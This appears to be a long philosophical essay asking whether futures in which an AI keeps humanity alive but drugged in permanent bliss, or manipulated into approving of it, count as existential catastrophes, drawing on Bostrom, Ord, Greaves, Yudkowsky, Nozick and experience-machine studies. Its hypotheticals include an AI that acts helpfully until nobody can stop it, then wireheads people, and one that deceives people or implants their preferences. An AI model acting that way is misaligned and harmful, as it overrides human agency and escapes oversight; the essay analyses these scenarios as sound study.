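# Is a manipulated or wireheaded but surviving humanity an existential catastrophe?

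## When does a future with living humans count as an existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Extinction is the obvious case, but the philosophers who developed the term also meant it to cover some futures in which people survive. In several accounts of how advanced AI could go wrong, everyone stays alive but is drugged, deceived, or remade to approve of whatever the AI does. Whether these outcomes count as existential catastrophes depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on what makes a life good.

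Humans survive in both of the following futures. In future A, engineers build an AI to maximise human satisfaction, and it keeps everyone on Earth in drugged bliss, fed and safe, for as long as the species lasts. In future B, people work, marry, quarrel and vote, but they believe and want what an AI has led them to, by means that bypass their judgement.

Future A is a case of wireheading, which means producing pleasure directly in the brain, by electrode, drug or redesign, regardless of what the person does or what happens to them. AI researchers also use the word for a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal, which is a different problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea of wireheading people familiar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of its examples, summarised by the technology-ethics website IEET, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it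 paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. If they forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, adds that an AI with such a goal might behave helpfully for years and turn to electrodes only once nobody could stop it.

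### What the definitions require

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the second half to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and his explanation that "humanity" includes any new moral agents we give rise to. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms such a catastrophe can take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in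 a form with little or no value.

In all of these, death is only one way of losing the potential. In 2002, Bostrom listed permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison, along with a fatal accident, as "terminal" outcomes for a single person. Future A looks a lot like the brain injury, applied to everyone. Future B fits less well, because Bostrom described the survivors of a terminal outcome as people who have largely lost the chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. The people in B do live the life they aspire to, since the AI gave them their aspirations.

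On Ord's account, at least, their approval doesn't stop B from being an existential catastrophe. Ord sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In his scheme, which the EA Forum wiki entry *Dystopia* sets out, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Both A and B resemble the desired kind. The entry's example of a desired dystopia is a world that has passed to digital minds which insist their lives are worth living, though none of them is conscious.

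Bostrom's classes of existential risk are harder to apply, and he published two versions of them. In his 2002 paper, he calls sudden extinction a "bang" and names three other classes. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of greatly enhanced beings. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value.

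Future A is most naturally a shriek, since Bostrom's list of shrieks includes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. B could fit any of the three categories. If the AI holds people at roughly their present level, B resembles the static world order of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Bostrom gives as an example of a crunch and which mind-control technology might protect against revolt. But according to Bostrom's footnote, the result would be a shriek if a superintelligence held humanity back, unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. If competition, acting through AI, wore away human values over a long period, B would be closer to a whimper.

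Bostrom's 2013 classes are defined in terms of technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the attainable value and can't feasibly be put right. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. By "humanity" Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an AI's technology counts as ours, and a world controlled by a very capable AI would normally be a flawed realisation. He describes one kind of flawed realisation that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient, which is close to A. B violates a condition he sets for reaching maturity well, that our values and preferences should not become corrupted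 on the way.

If the AI froze technology instead, both futures would be permanent stagnation. Bostrom points out that extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive categories, while the other two require a value judgement. Oddly, then, a future of blissful humans under an AI that never reaches technological maturity counts as an existential catastrophe however good the bliss is. If the AI did reach technological maturity, the same future would count only if one judged the bliss to be worth little.

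Recent writing on AI tends to use plainer labels. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, as an endpoint separate from both collapse and extinction, and notes that it need not begin with an acute disaster. A and B are both cases of permanent disempowerment. Other authors still use the terms loosely. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, acknowledges the wider definition of "existential risk" but then uses the term interchangeably with "extinction risk". Surveys that ask how likely "doom" is have the same ambiguity.

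### From potential to expected value

These definitions depend mainly on the word "potential", and Torres (2015) argued in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that there is no fact of the matter about what it means. A transhumanist may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness, and by that standard future A might seem to fulfil humanity's potential. Torres also found "intelligent life" vague, since it is unclear whether surviving chimpanzees would be enough, and "permanent" too strict, because it excludes a civilisation that is crippled for billions of years and then recovers.

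Torres's most telling case concerns digital minds copied from a single religious extremist. They wipe out humanity, colonise the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth survives with its potential intact, so under Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred, although Bostrom plainly regards such an event as one. A version without the killing is directly relevant to A, since the AI's own civilisation might flourish in space while the humans lie sedated on Earth. Torres proposed to define the victims as our current population or any future population that we care about. This handles the extremist case but makes the definition depend on our values, so people who care about different populations will disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe.

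Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, addressed another difficulty, which is that potential comes in degrees. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to avoid it. But if we call it one and humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The regime's arrival then counts. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is another existential catastrophe, and a successful escape is the opposite, which they call an existential eucatastrophe.

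Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the dictatorship about a 1% chance of being overthrown and uses the case to test what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship has hardly reduced it, because the free future is still possible. (Taken literally, perhaps nothing could reduce it, since a quantum fluctuation might reassemble an extinct humanity atom by atom.) If it means the value to expect if humanity follows the best course open to it, the
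definition also fails, because we worry about permanent dictatorship precisely as a case where humanity does not follow that course. The remaining option is the probability-weighted average value of the possible futures, which Greaves thinks it is less confusing to call "expected value" than "potential". The same reasoning applies to a version of future A in which there is a 1% chance that somebody switches off the drugs.

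On Greaves's preferred definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value, with immediate and painless extinction as the baseline. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

E(before) − E(after C) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)],

where α is whatever fraction one regards as large.

For future B, it matters whose probabilities go into the average. The people of B think things are going well, so their own forecast may never drop. Greaves considers a similar case, in which AI has made a dictatorship permanent but only its inner circle knows this, and the resistance still has hope. The takeover should still count as the catastrophe. So Greaves uses the evaluator's evidence, rather than the victims', to judge how good the future would be if the event happened. If the people of B later found out what the AI had done to them, the discovery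 would be evidence of a catastrophe rather than a catastrophe itself.

Applying these definitions requires some view about what is valuable. Greaves acknowledges that a definition of this kind is evaluative, so people with different values may disagree about which events it covers. Someone who accepts hedonism, the view that pleasure and the absence of pain are all that makes a life good for the person living it, might rank A above anything humanity is now heading for. Conversely, in the EA Forum entry's example, a classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia if everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because a world optimised for pleasure would contain so much more of it. Bostrom suggests treating moral uncertainty somewhat like factual uncertainty. Even if we know exactly what will happen, we can call it an existential risk if we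 reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. This gives us a reason to be cautious about A, but it doesn't settle how good or bad A would be.

### A worked example

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the expected value of the future today is 40, averaged over all the good and bad ways things might go. An AI then acts, leaving a 95% chance of a permanent future A, worth w, and a 5% chance that humanity recovers to an expected value of 40. The new expected value is 0.95w + 2, so the share of expected value lost is 0.95 × (1 − w/40).

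| Worth of future A (w) | Expected value afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 95% lost |
| 20 | 21 | 47.5% lost |
| 40 | 40 | no change |
| 80 | 78 | 95% gained |

If drugged bliss is worth nothing, the AI's action is almost as bad as extinction. If it is worth 20, half of what we could otherwise expect, the verdict depends on α, the share of expected value that must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. Here the loss is 47.5%, just under the lower threshold. The loss reaches 50% only if w, the value of drugged bliss, is below about 19, and it reaches 90% only if w is below about 2. Anyone who uses the 90% threshold must therefore think A is nearly worthless before calling it an existential catastrophe.

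A loss that misses the threshold can still be large. Losing 47.5% of the expected value is as bad, on this scale, as a 47.5% chance of immediate extinction. People disagree about how often such middling cases would arise. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if the likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless, and they reject that picture. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of their paper, replied that most of the lasting changes MacAskill and Assadi have in mind would leave less than 10% of the value, and so would be existential catastrophes anyway.

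At w = 80, expected value instead rises, nearly doubling. Greaves defines a eucatastrophe as an increase comparable to the whole existing expected value, so the AI's drugging of everyone counts as one. Bostrom's definition can give the opposite answer even if A is worth 80. As Cotton-Barratt and Ord remark, it compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach. If the best attainable future is worth 1,000, a permanent 80 is a small part of that potential and therefore a flawed realisation.

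The 5% chance of recovery also matters. If it were 50%, even a worthless A would reduce expected value by only half. For the loss to pass the 90% threshold, the chance of recovery has to be under 10%. Greaves includes permanence in the definition because of a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could be worse overall than extinction, yet humanity's later future would be unharmed. A drugged century followed by full recovery would likewise not be an existential catastrophe on this definition. But someone has to bring about the recovery, and the people in A are in no state to try, while the people in B don't think there is anything to recover from.

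Two questions therefore remain about any such future: how much value is left in it, and whether the loss is permanent.

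## Would a future of wireheaded people be worth almost nothing?

In the worked example, the verdict on future A depended mostly on w, the value of drugged bliss. The best-known argument for putting w close to zero comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2009 he argued that human value is fragile, in the sense that a future missing just one component of what people value could be worth almost nothing.

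### The fragility argument

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that people value many things and that these don't all reduce to happiness. He had defended this earlier in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), which begins with the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that happiness plays a part in most of our decisions, but a hedonist has to show that we have no other ultimate aim, and he thinks that is plainly false. He values a person taking joy in something they really have discovered. The person matters too, so he would see no value in a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw.

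Yudkowsky then removes one component at a time. A mind with nearly all our values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that kept our pleasures but didn't care whether they were about anything real would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. In each case, he thinks almost all the value is gone even though most of the list survives.

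The last step in the argument is that the loss would be permanent. On Yudkowsky's account, human values come from our particular evolutionary history, and other minds have no reason to arrive at them. An AI without our dislike of repetition would have no motive to acquire it. Once the value has disappeared from every mind with the power to act on it, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back".

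The closest of Yudkowsky's three minds to A is the one whose feelings have no real objects, though none of the three is a drugged human being. He describes that mind as having become its own experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device for giving people any experiences they like. He also says that losing a single component would be fatal only in some cases, and he doesn't require the future to look human. If things go right, he expects a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures we can't begin to understand. Applying his argument to A therefore requires working out which components A lacks and whether those are the fatal ones to lose.

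Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities he would pick as most important if he had to choose. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. "Most" is a weaker claim than "almost all", so it would meet Greaves's 50% threshold but perhaps not the 90% one. The people in A are conscious, but they have little occasion for sympathy, since they barely notice one another. They also fail Yudkowsky's boredom test. He allows endless repetition of very basic things, such as breathing, and of very general ones, such as thinking, but between those levels he wants a steady supply of experiences that teach us something. Changing the colours in a video game doesn't make it a new game, and changing the kind of bliss presumably wouldn't make it a new experience in this sense.

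### Does a missing component multiply or subtract?

If A lacks two things that matter, whether it is worth almost nothing depends on how the components of value combine. Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) suggests treating the value of the future as a product of several factors. In its toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, but the expected product of N factors is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, and even a future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.034.

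Whether we multiply or average matters a lot for A. Suppose only pleasure, novelty and contact with reality count, and each gets a score out of 1. The scores below are invented.

| Future | Pleasure | Novelty | Contact with reality | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Mediocre but free | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Very good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

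If we would otherwise get the mediocre free future, moving to A loses 20% of the value when we average, which is a moderate disappointment. When we multiply, it loses 92%, which is an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold.

Forethought supports multiplication with the example of people whose lives go well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. Their overall wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. This suggests that one bad factor can spoil the others, but it is far from supporting Yudkowsky's conclusion, because hardly anyone thinks such a life is worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky's claim in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* is also weaker than his later one. He says there that his intuition requires both the feeling and its real object for "full value", so the feeling alone could still have some value.

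The components may not all work the same way. Consciousness looks like a multiplier, at least for anyone who thinks that nothing can go well or badly in a world without experience. Novelty is harder to place because it depends on whether repeated experiences add value. If the second run of an identical experience adds nothing, then a billion years of replays is worth no more than the first run, and losing novelty destroys nearly all the value. If each run counts in full, repetition doesn't reduce the value of those years at all. Readers of Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* disagreed about this. One pointed out that some people happily play Mario Kart thousands of times, and another that strawberries become enjoyable again if you wait six months. These examples show that people tolerate more repetition than Yudkowsky suggests, although the Mario Kart players also do other things between games.

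### Objections to the argument

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 argument accepted that boredom matters but thought competition would preserve it. Animals that seem untroubled by monotony, such as spiders and sea urchins, mostly have small brains, short lives and many offspring, and live in a narrow range of conditions. Parrots, dogs and humans, which have to learn, suffer from boredom. The reader argued that if intelligent minds keep competing and changing their surroundings, only those that keep learning will stay powerful, and they will need something like boredom.

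Yudkowsky thinks a mind can learn without it. He expects a machine built to make paperclips to look for better methods for as long as searching is worthwhile, and then to use the best one repeatedly. Competition might keep searching worthwhile for longer, but that wouldn't help the people in A, because a single AI controls their world. Even if rivals kept it searching, it would have no reason to wake the humans. In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also found no strong reason to think that dividing the future among many AIs would make it better by our standards; one might fill its share with paperclips and another with staples.

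The AI researcher Katja Grace raised a different doubt in 2019. The usual examples of fragility leave out some value entirely, as a person might when trying to list everything that matters. Grace expected a system that learned our values from data to make smaller errors. She compared forgetting consciousness to forgetting that faces have nostrils, which software that learns from pictures of faces seldom does. The result might be a future we would recognise as a wonderful utopia, though not the best possible one. Others replied that such a system should be tested at the extreme, by whether the most facelike image it can find still looks like a face. Grace's objection concerns how likely a drastic omission is, but in A one has already happened. It is more relevant to B, where people keep most of what they had and the fault is harder to see.

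Carlsmith, too, thinks that much depends on how hard the AI pursues its goal. Someone who believes welfare is pleasure and someone who believes it is getting what you want will agree about most policies today, because the same things tend to provide both. But if they had complete control over human brains, they would build very different worlds. An AI that pursued maximum satisfaction without restraint would produce Future A.

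Forethought describes a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without autonomy or growth. That future has lost almost all its value if achievement, knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a rich civilisation of artists and explorers is a tragic waste, because its resources could have supported happiness machines instead. A hedonist can therefore accept that value is fragile and still conclude that A is the good outcome.

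### Almost nothing compared with what?

Forethought measures value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, roughly what we would get if things went exceptionally well, is 1. It defines the values in between using gambles. A future is worth less than 0.5 if getting it for certain is worse than a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. Anyone who says that A is worth less than 0.01 must therefore think that getting A for certain is worse than a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction. Many people who find A repellent might hesitate to accept that.

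On this scale, pleasant futures can also have little value. Forethought imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, free and wonderfully happy, living on a restored Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, this world achieves almost none of the value possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation that reached every accessible galaxy could still fall far short if the best uses of matter and energy are many times better than the typical good ones, which Forethought thinks likely.

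A future can be worth almost nothing compared with the best one and still be very good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best attainable value as barren or neutral. Our own world with all the pain removed might score no higher. Yudkowsky means something harsher, a future so dull and pointless that nobody would mourn its loss. Showing that A is such a future would require looking at the lives in it, because the size of the universe can't establish that.

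### The case for bliss

A hedonist rejects Yudkowsky's first premise, and so thinks nothing is missing from A. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, responds to the objection that wireheading would be boring. Rats with an electrode in the right part of the brain will press a lever up to 10,000 times an hour and cross an electrified grid to reach it. Pearce argues that we tire of food, drink and sex, but never of direct stimulation of the pleasure centres. Boredom is itself a brain state, he argues, and the right stimulation makes it impossible, so wireheading seems monotonous only to an onlooker.

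This is a good answer to the worry that the people in A would get bored, but not to Yudkowsky's view that the repetition is bad however it feels. The rat experiments are also weaker evidence than they look. Wanting and enjoying depend on partly separate brain systems, so an animal might press the lever frantically and enjoy it very little. Pearce mentions the theory that dopamine drives desire while certain opioid receptors produce pleasure.

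Something like this may have happened to a patient described in a 1986 case report, which *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) quotes at length. Surgeons had given her an electrode for chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. If the AI in A stimulated the wrong circuits, everyone on Earth might crave more without enjoying anything, and a hedonist would have good reason to be appalled. Jeff Kaufman discusses this possibility in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* but doesn't think it a great stretch that we could learn to target pleasure itself, and an AI able to create A presumably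 could do so.

Other defences appeal to what people would choose. In the comments on *Welcome to Heaven*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong that argued for wireheading, Wei Dai suggested that a friendly AI might tell us we would prefer it if we knew what it felt like. *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* replied that nobody can be wrong about what they want. That seems too strong, since people often get what they wanted and find they don't like it. But people who refuse wireheading usually know that the bliss would feel wonderful. They refuse because they also care about other things, and they would learn nothing new about whether those things matter by trying it.

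In a more gradual version, most people would accept a slightly better mood, and once used to it they would accept a little more. After enough repetitions they are one step from full wireheading, having found no obvious place to stop. The sequence shows that wireheading has no sharp boundary, but the end could still be worse than the middle, because each step might also remove a little of a person's interest in everything else.

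The most serious defenders of engineered pleasure want something better than A. Pearce warns against a "wirehead rut" and would rather redesign people so that their moods range from good to sublime while they remain clever, curious and concerned for others. *Wireheading Done Right*, from the consciousness research institute QRI, proposes combining bliss with a systematic exploration of possible conscious states. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life value once machines do everything better than we can. He puts pleasure first among the things that would remain and treats it as a very large good, but he adds others, including richly textured experience, activities people do for their own sake, and ties to other people and to traditions.

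A strict hedonist can treat anything beyond pleasure as optional, but everyone else has to decide how much value pleasure has on its own. Argument may do little to settle that question. In a discussion under *Why No Wireheading* (2011), one participant observed that neither side could explain its verdict to the other.

### How much bliss there is

Even a strict hedonist has a reason to call A a catastrophe. The AI has drugged about eight billion people on one planet, and the reachable universe contains about 10²² stars. Suppose a free humanity had only a one-in-a-million chance of spreading to 1% of those stars and creating as much happiness around each one as A contains. The expected value of that chance would be 100 trillion times the value of A. If the AI uses the other stars for purposes that involve no happiness, a hedonist who adds up welfare would count nearly all the expected value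 as lost, even though every living person is in ecstasy. Kaufman makes the point more modestly, saying that it seems very important whether the future has ten billion happy people at a time or several orders of magnitude more, even though those extra people don't yet exist to want anything.

If the AI fills the universe with bliss, the same hedonist should think the outcome excellent. Sedated human bodies would probably play little part in it. In one of Forethought's examples, the most efficient arrangement might be a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, repeated as often as resources allow. Hedonists who add up welfare therefore can't judge a wireheaded future without knowing what the AI does with the rest of the universe.

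Some ways of valuing populations give scale less weight. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which *No Easy Eutopia* belongs, describes "variable-value" views, which combine total and average wellbeing. If the average counts for enough, eight billion people in ecstasy could be better than a galaxy of people who are merely content. Another approach limits how good the future can be, partly to avoid giving up a wonderful world for a tiny chance of a vast one. But Forethought points out that if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain many other civilisations, anything humanity adds is a small part of the total, so value is again nearly proportional to resources.

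If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and is fairly low, a blissful Earth might come close to it. A hedonist could then call A a success whatever happened to the other stars, provided the AI didn't create suffering there. That condition could be hard to meet. In Forethought's calculation, if good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, and one happy solar system reaches at least half of the upper limit, then one solar system's worth of misery among 10²² stars is enough to keep the whole future below half of the maximum value.

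### Is A better than extinction?

If total welfare is what matters, A is better than extinction as long as drugged bliss has any positive value. But the margin is tiny on a cosmic scale, because both outcomes lose nearly everything humanity might have achieved. The margin may also be temporary. Turchin and Denkenberger think wireheading alone is very unlikely to kill off humanity directly, but could contribute to our extinction because people would have fewer children and neglect themselves. In A the AI looks after everyone's health, but sedated people won't have children unless it arranges that too, and without children humanity would eventually die out. If the AI's own minds are conscious and happy, their welfare could easily outweigh the difference in human welfare between A and extinction.

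The two outcomes differ most in value for someone who cares only about people who already exist. Extinction kills all of them, while A gives each of them a safe and blissful life, perhaps a very long one. Such a person, if also a hedonist, may think A is the best thing that could happen to anyone now alive, better even than a flourishing free future. But if people's welfare depends on getting what they want, the value of A will vary from person to person. People who would sincerely choose death over permanent sedation may be worse off in A than if they had died.

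For someone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering, A and a painless extinction are about equally good for humans, since both end human misery. Either might be better than letting history continue. On a milder view, where suffering gets extra weight but pleasure still counts, A is better than extinction. On both views, what else the AI does could matter much more than the state of the humans. Forethought notes that from some suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe, so an AI that sedated everyone on Earth and left the stars alone could be close to ideal. If the AI also ran enormous numbers of miserable digital workers, the result would be far worse than extinction, however happy the people on Earth were.

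## Is a contented life still good if it rests on deception or implanted preferences?

Most complaints about drugged bliss don't apply to Future B. Its people have friends, work and new experiences, and some make real discoveries. If something is wrong with their lives, it must be that many of their beliefs are false, or that an AI decided what they would want. Philosophers usually discuss such lives using Robert Nozick's experience machine, though the machine resembles B less than it first seems to.

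### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who can give people any experiences they like. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes on the brain and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly between choices. While inside, they believe that everything is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

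Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to act in the world, not just feel as if we had. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then tried to improve on it with a "transformation machine", which would first turn us into whoever we would like to be, and a "result machine", which would bring about in the world whatever we would have brought about. He still objected that the machines would be living our lives for us.

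Nozick concluded that something besides experience matters to us, which counts against hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first is that most people value reality, so reality is valuable. This is invalid because most people could be wrong. The second, better version is that so many people care about reality, and the best explanation is that it is good for us. Other explanations are possible, which is why psychologists' methods became relevant.

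In 1989 Nozick added a case of deception without any machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, and never finds out that the critics and his friends are laughing at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Nozick thought few of us would want such a life for our own children, however happy it felt.

### Wireheading, the machine and future B

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish pleasure with hardly any content (wireheading), rich experiences of a life that isn't real (the experience machine), and a real life with implanted beliefs or wants. Some theories of wellbeing treat these very differently. Kraut (2024) describes experientialism, on which only experiences make a life go well, but pleasure is just one of the things that make an experience good. An experientialist could think wireheading nearly worthless, because its experiences have so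 little content, and still think the experience machine excellent.

Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine apply unevenly too.

| What we want | Wireheading | Experience machine | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do things | Lost | Lost, though it feels otherwise | Kept |
| To be a certain sort of person | Lost | Lost | Kept, but the AI chose which sort |
| Contact with a deeper reality | Lost | Lost | Kept, except where the AI deceives |

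If the AI in B works mainly by deception, its people resemble the deceived artist. If it tells them the truth and changes only what they want, none of the three reasons clearly applies. Someone who loves gardening because an AI arranged it still gardens, is a gardener and knows the soil. Nozick's complaint that machines would be living our lives for us may still have some force, since choosing one's aims is part of living, but it is much vaguer than the complaint about the tank.

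The people in A and B also never chose their situation, whereas Nozick's customers sign up, and in his 1989 version the operators are friendly and trustworthy aliens. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes a harsher case, in which the victim is "imprisoned in a vat, alone forever, duped", and says you wouldn't wish that on someone you love. Most people would agree, but presumably the kidnapping is part of what horrifies them. An AI that drugs or manipulates people wrongs them even if they end up happier. That wrong falls mostly on the first generation, who lose the life they would otherwise have led. People born into B three centuries later lose no such life, so whether their future is bad depends on what it lacks.

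### What people choose

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's experience machine mainly because they dislike giving up the life they have. In a 2010 study, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, he told undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life had taken place in such a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when the scenario gave no details of their real life, 13% when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people valued reality as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have chosen the artist's life.

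Each version had only 24 respondents, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure between about 35% and 72%. Leaving the machine might also have meant losing everyone they knew. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the scenario doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine has become the status quo.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove it. He gave questionnaires to four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy, and each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

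In Weijers's least biased version, the students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences had come from the machine. Asked to ignore the effects on anyone else, about 55% of 77 students said Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only mental states matter to wellbeing.

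In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later broke down the rise of about 40 percentage points in support for the machine. Removing irrelevant details added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality added another 12. So status quo bias matters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

Boris's machine was also far more enjoyable than his real life, so the students may have valued reality but valued pleasure more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and put the question to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom chose reality. He didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting that the choice made no difference. A deeper problem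 is that choosing reality in this version meant giving up no happiness, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it.

The experiments suggest that most people give reality some weight, but many would trade it for enough pleasure. This makes it harder to class a universal experience machine with extinction. An existential catastrophe has to destroy most of the future's value, and about half of Weijers's students thought life in the machine was better for Boris.

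Professional philosophers are less inclined to enter the machine. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, describes a survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, which included the question "would you enter?". Of the 1,642 who answered, 13% said yes or leaned that way, 77% said no, and 10% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The question left respondents to fill in the details of the machine. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers later wondered whether they should have asked if entering was rational. Philosophers may not be better judges of the matter. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which the encyclopedia summarises, they were only slightly more consistent than non-philosophers across different versions of the scenario.

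People may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to whether life in it would be good for them. A parent might refuse because of their children. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also cites risk aversion. When Weijers asked 140 Americans online about a machine for themselves, 42% said they should accept. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% said so. If an AI put everyone in a machine at once, nobody would have a reason to refuse for the sake of family or friends outside.

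Moral reasons confound a test of hedonism, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for the person. But they may be relevant to judging the future of humanity. Someone could think that people in machines have excellent lives and still regret a world in which nobody helps anyone.

### If they approve, who has lost anything?

Suppose the people of B learn all the facts and say they are happy as they are. We could judge whether they have lost anything by the usual preference-satisfaction view, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. This view implies that deception is bad for Nozick's artist, who wants a faithful wife and doesn't have one. But it doesn't clearly imply that implanting the wants themselves is bad.

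Suppose a woman wants ten things and has six of them. If an AI deletes her four unmet wants, the share of her wants that are satisfied rises from 60% to 100%, though she has gained nothing. If we count satisfied wants instead, deleting the other four doesn't raise the total, but the AI could raise it by giving her a thousand new wants that are easily satisfied, such as wanting the sun to rise tomorrow.

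A preference theorist might reply that the preferences of earlier people count as well. Many people alive today want their descendants to think for themselves, and B frustrates that preference. But B is still good for everyone born later on this view, so it isn't much of a catastrophe if later generations are numerous.

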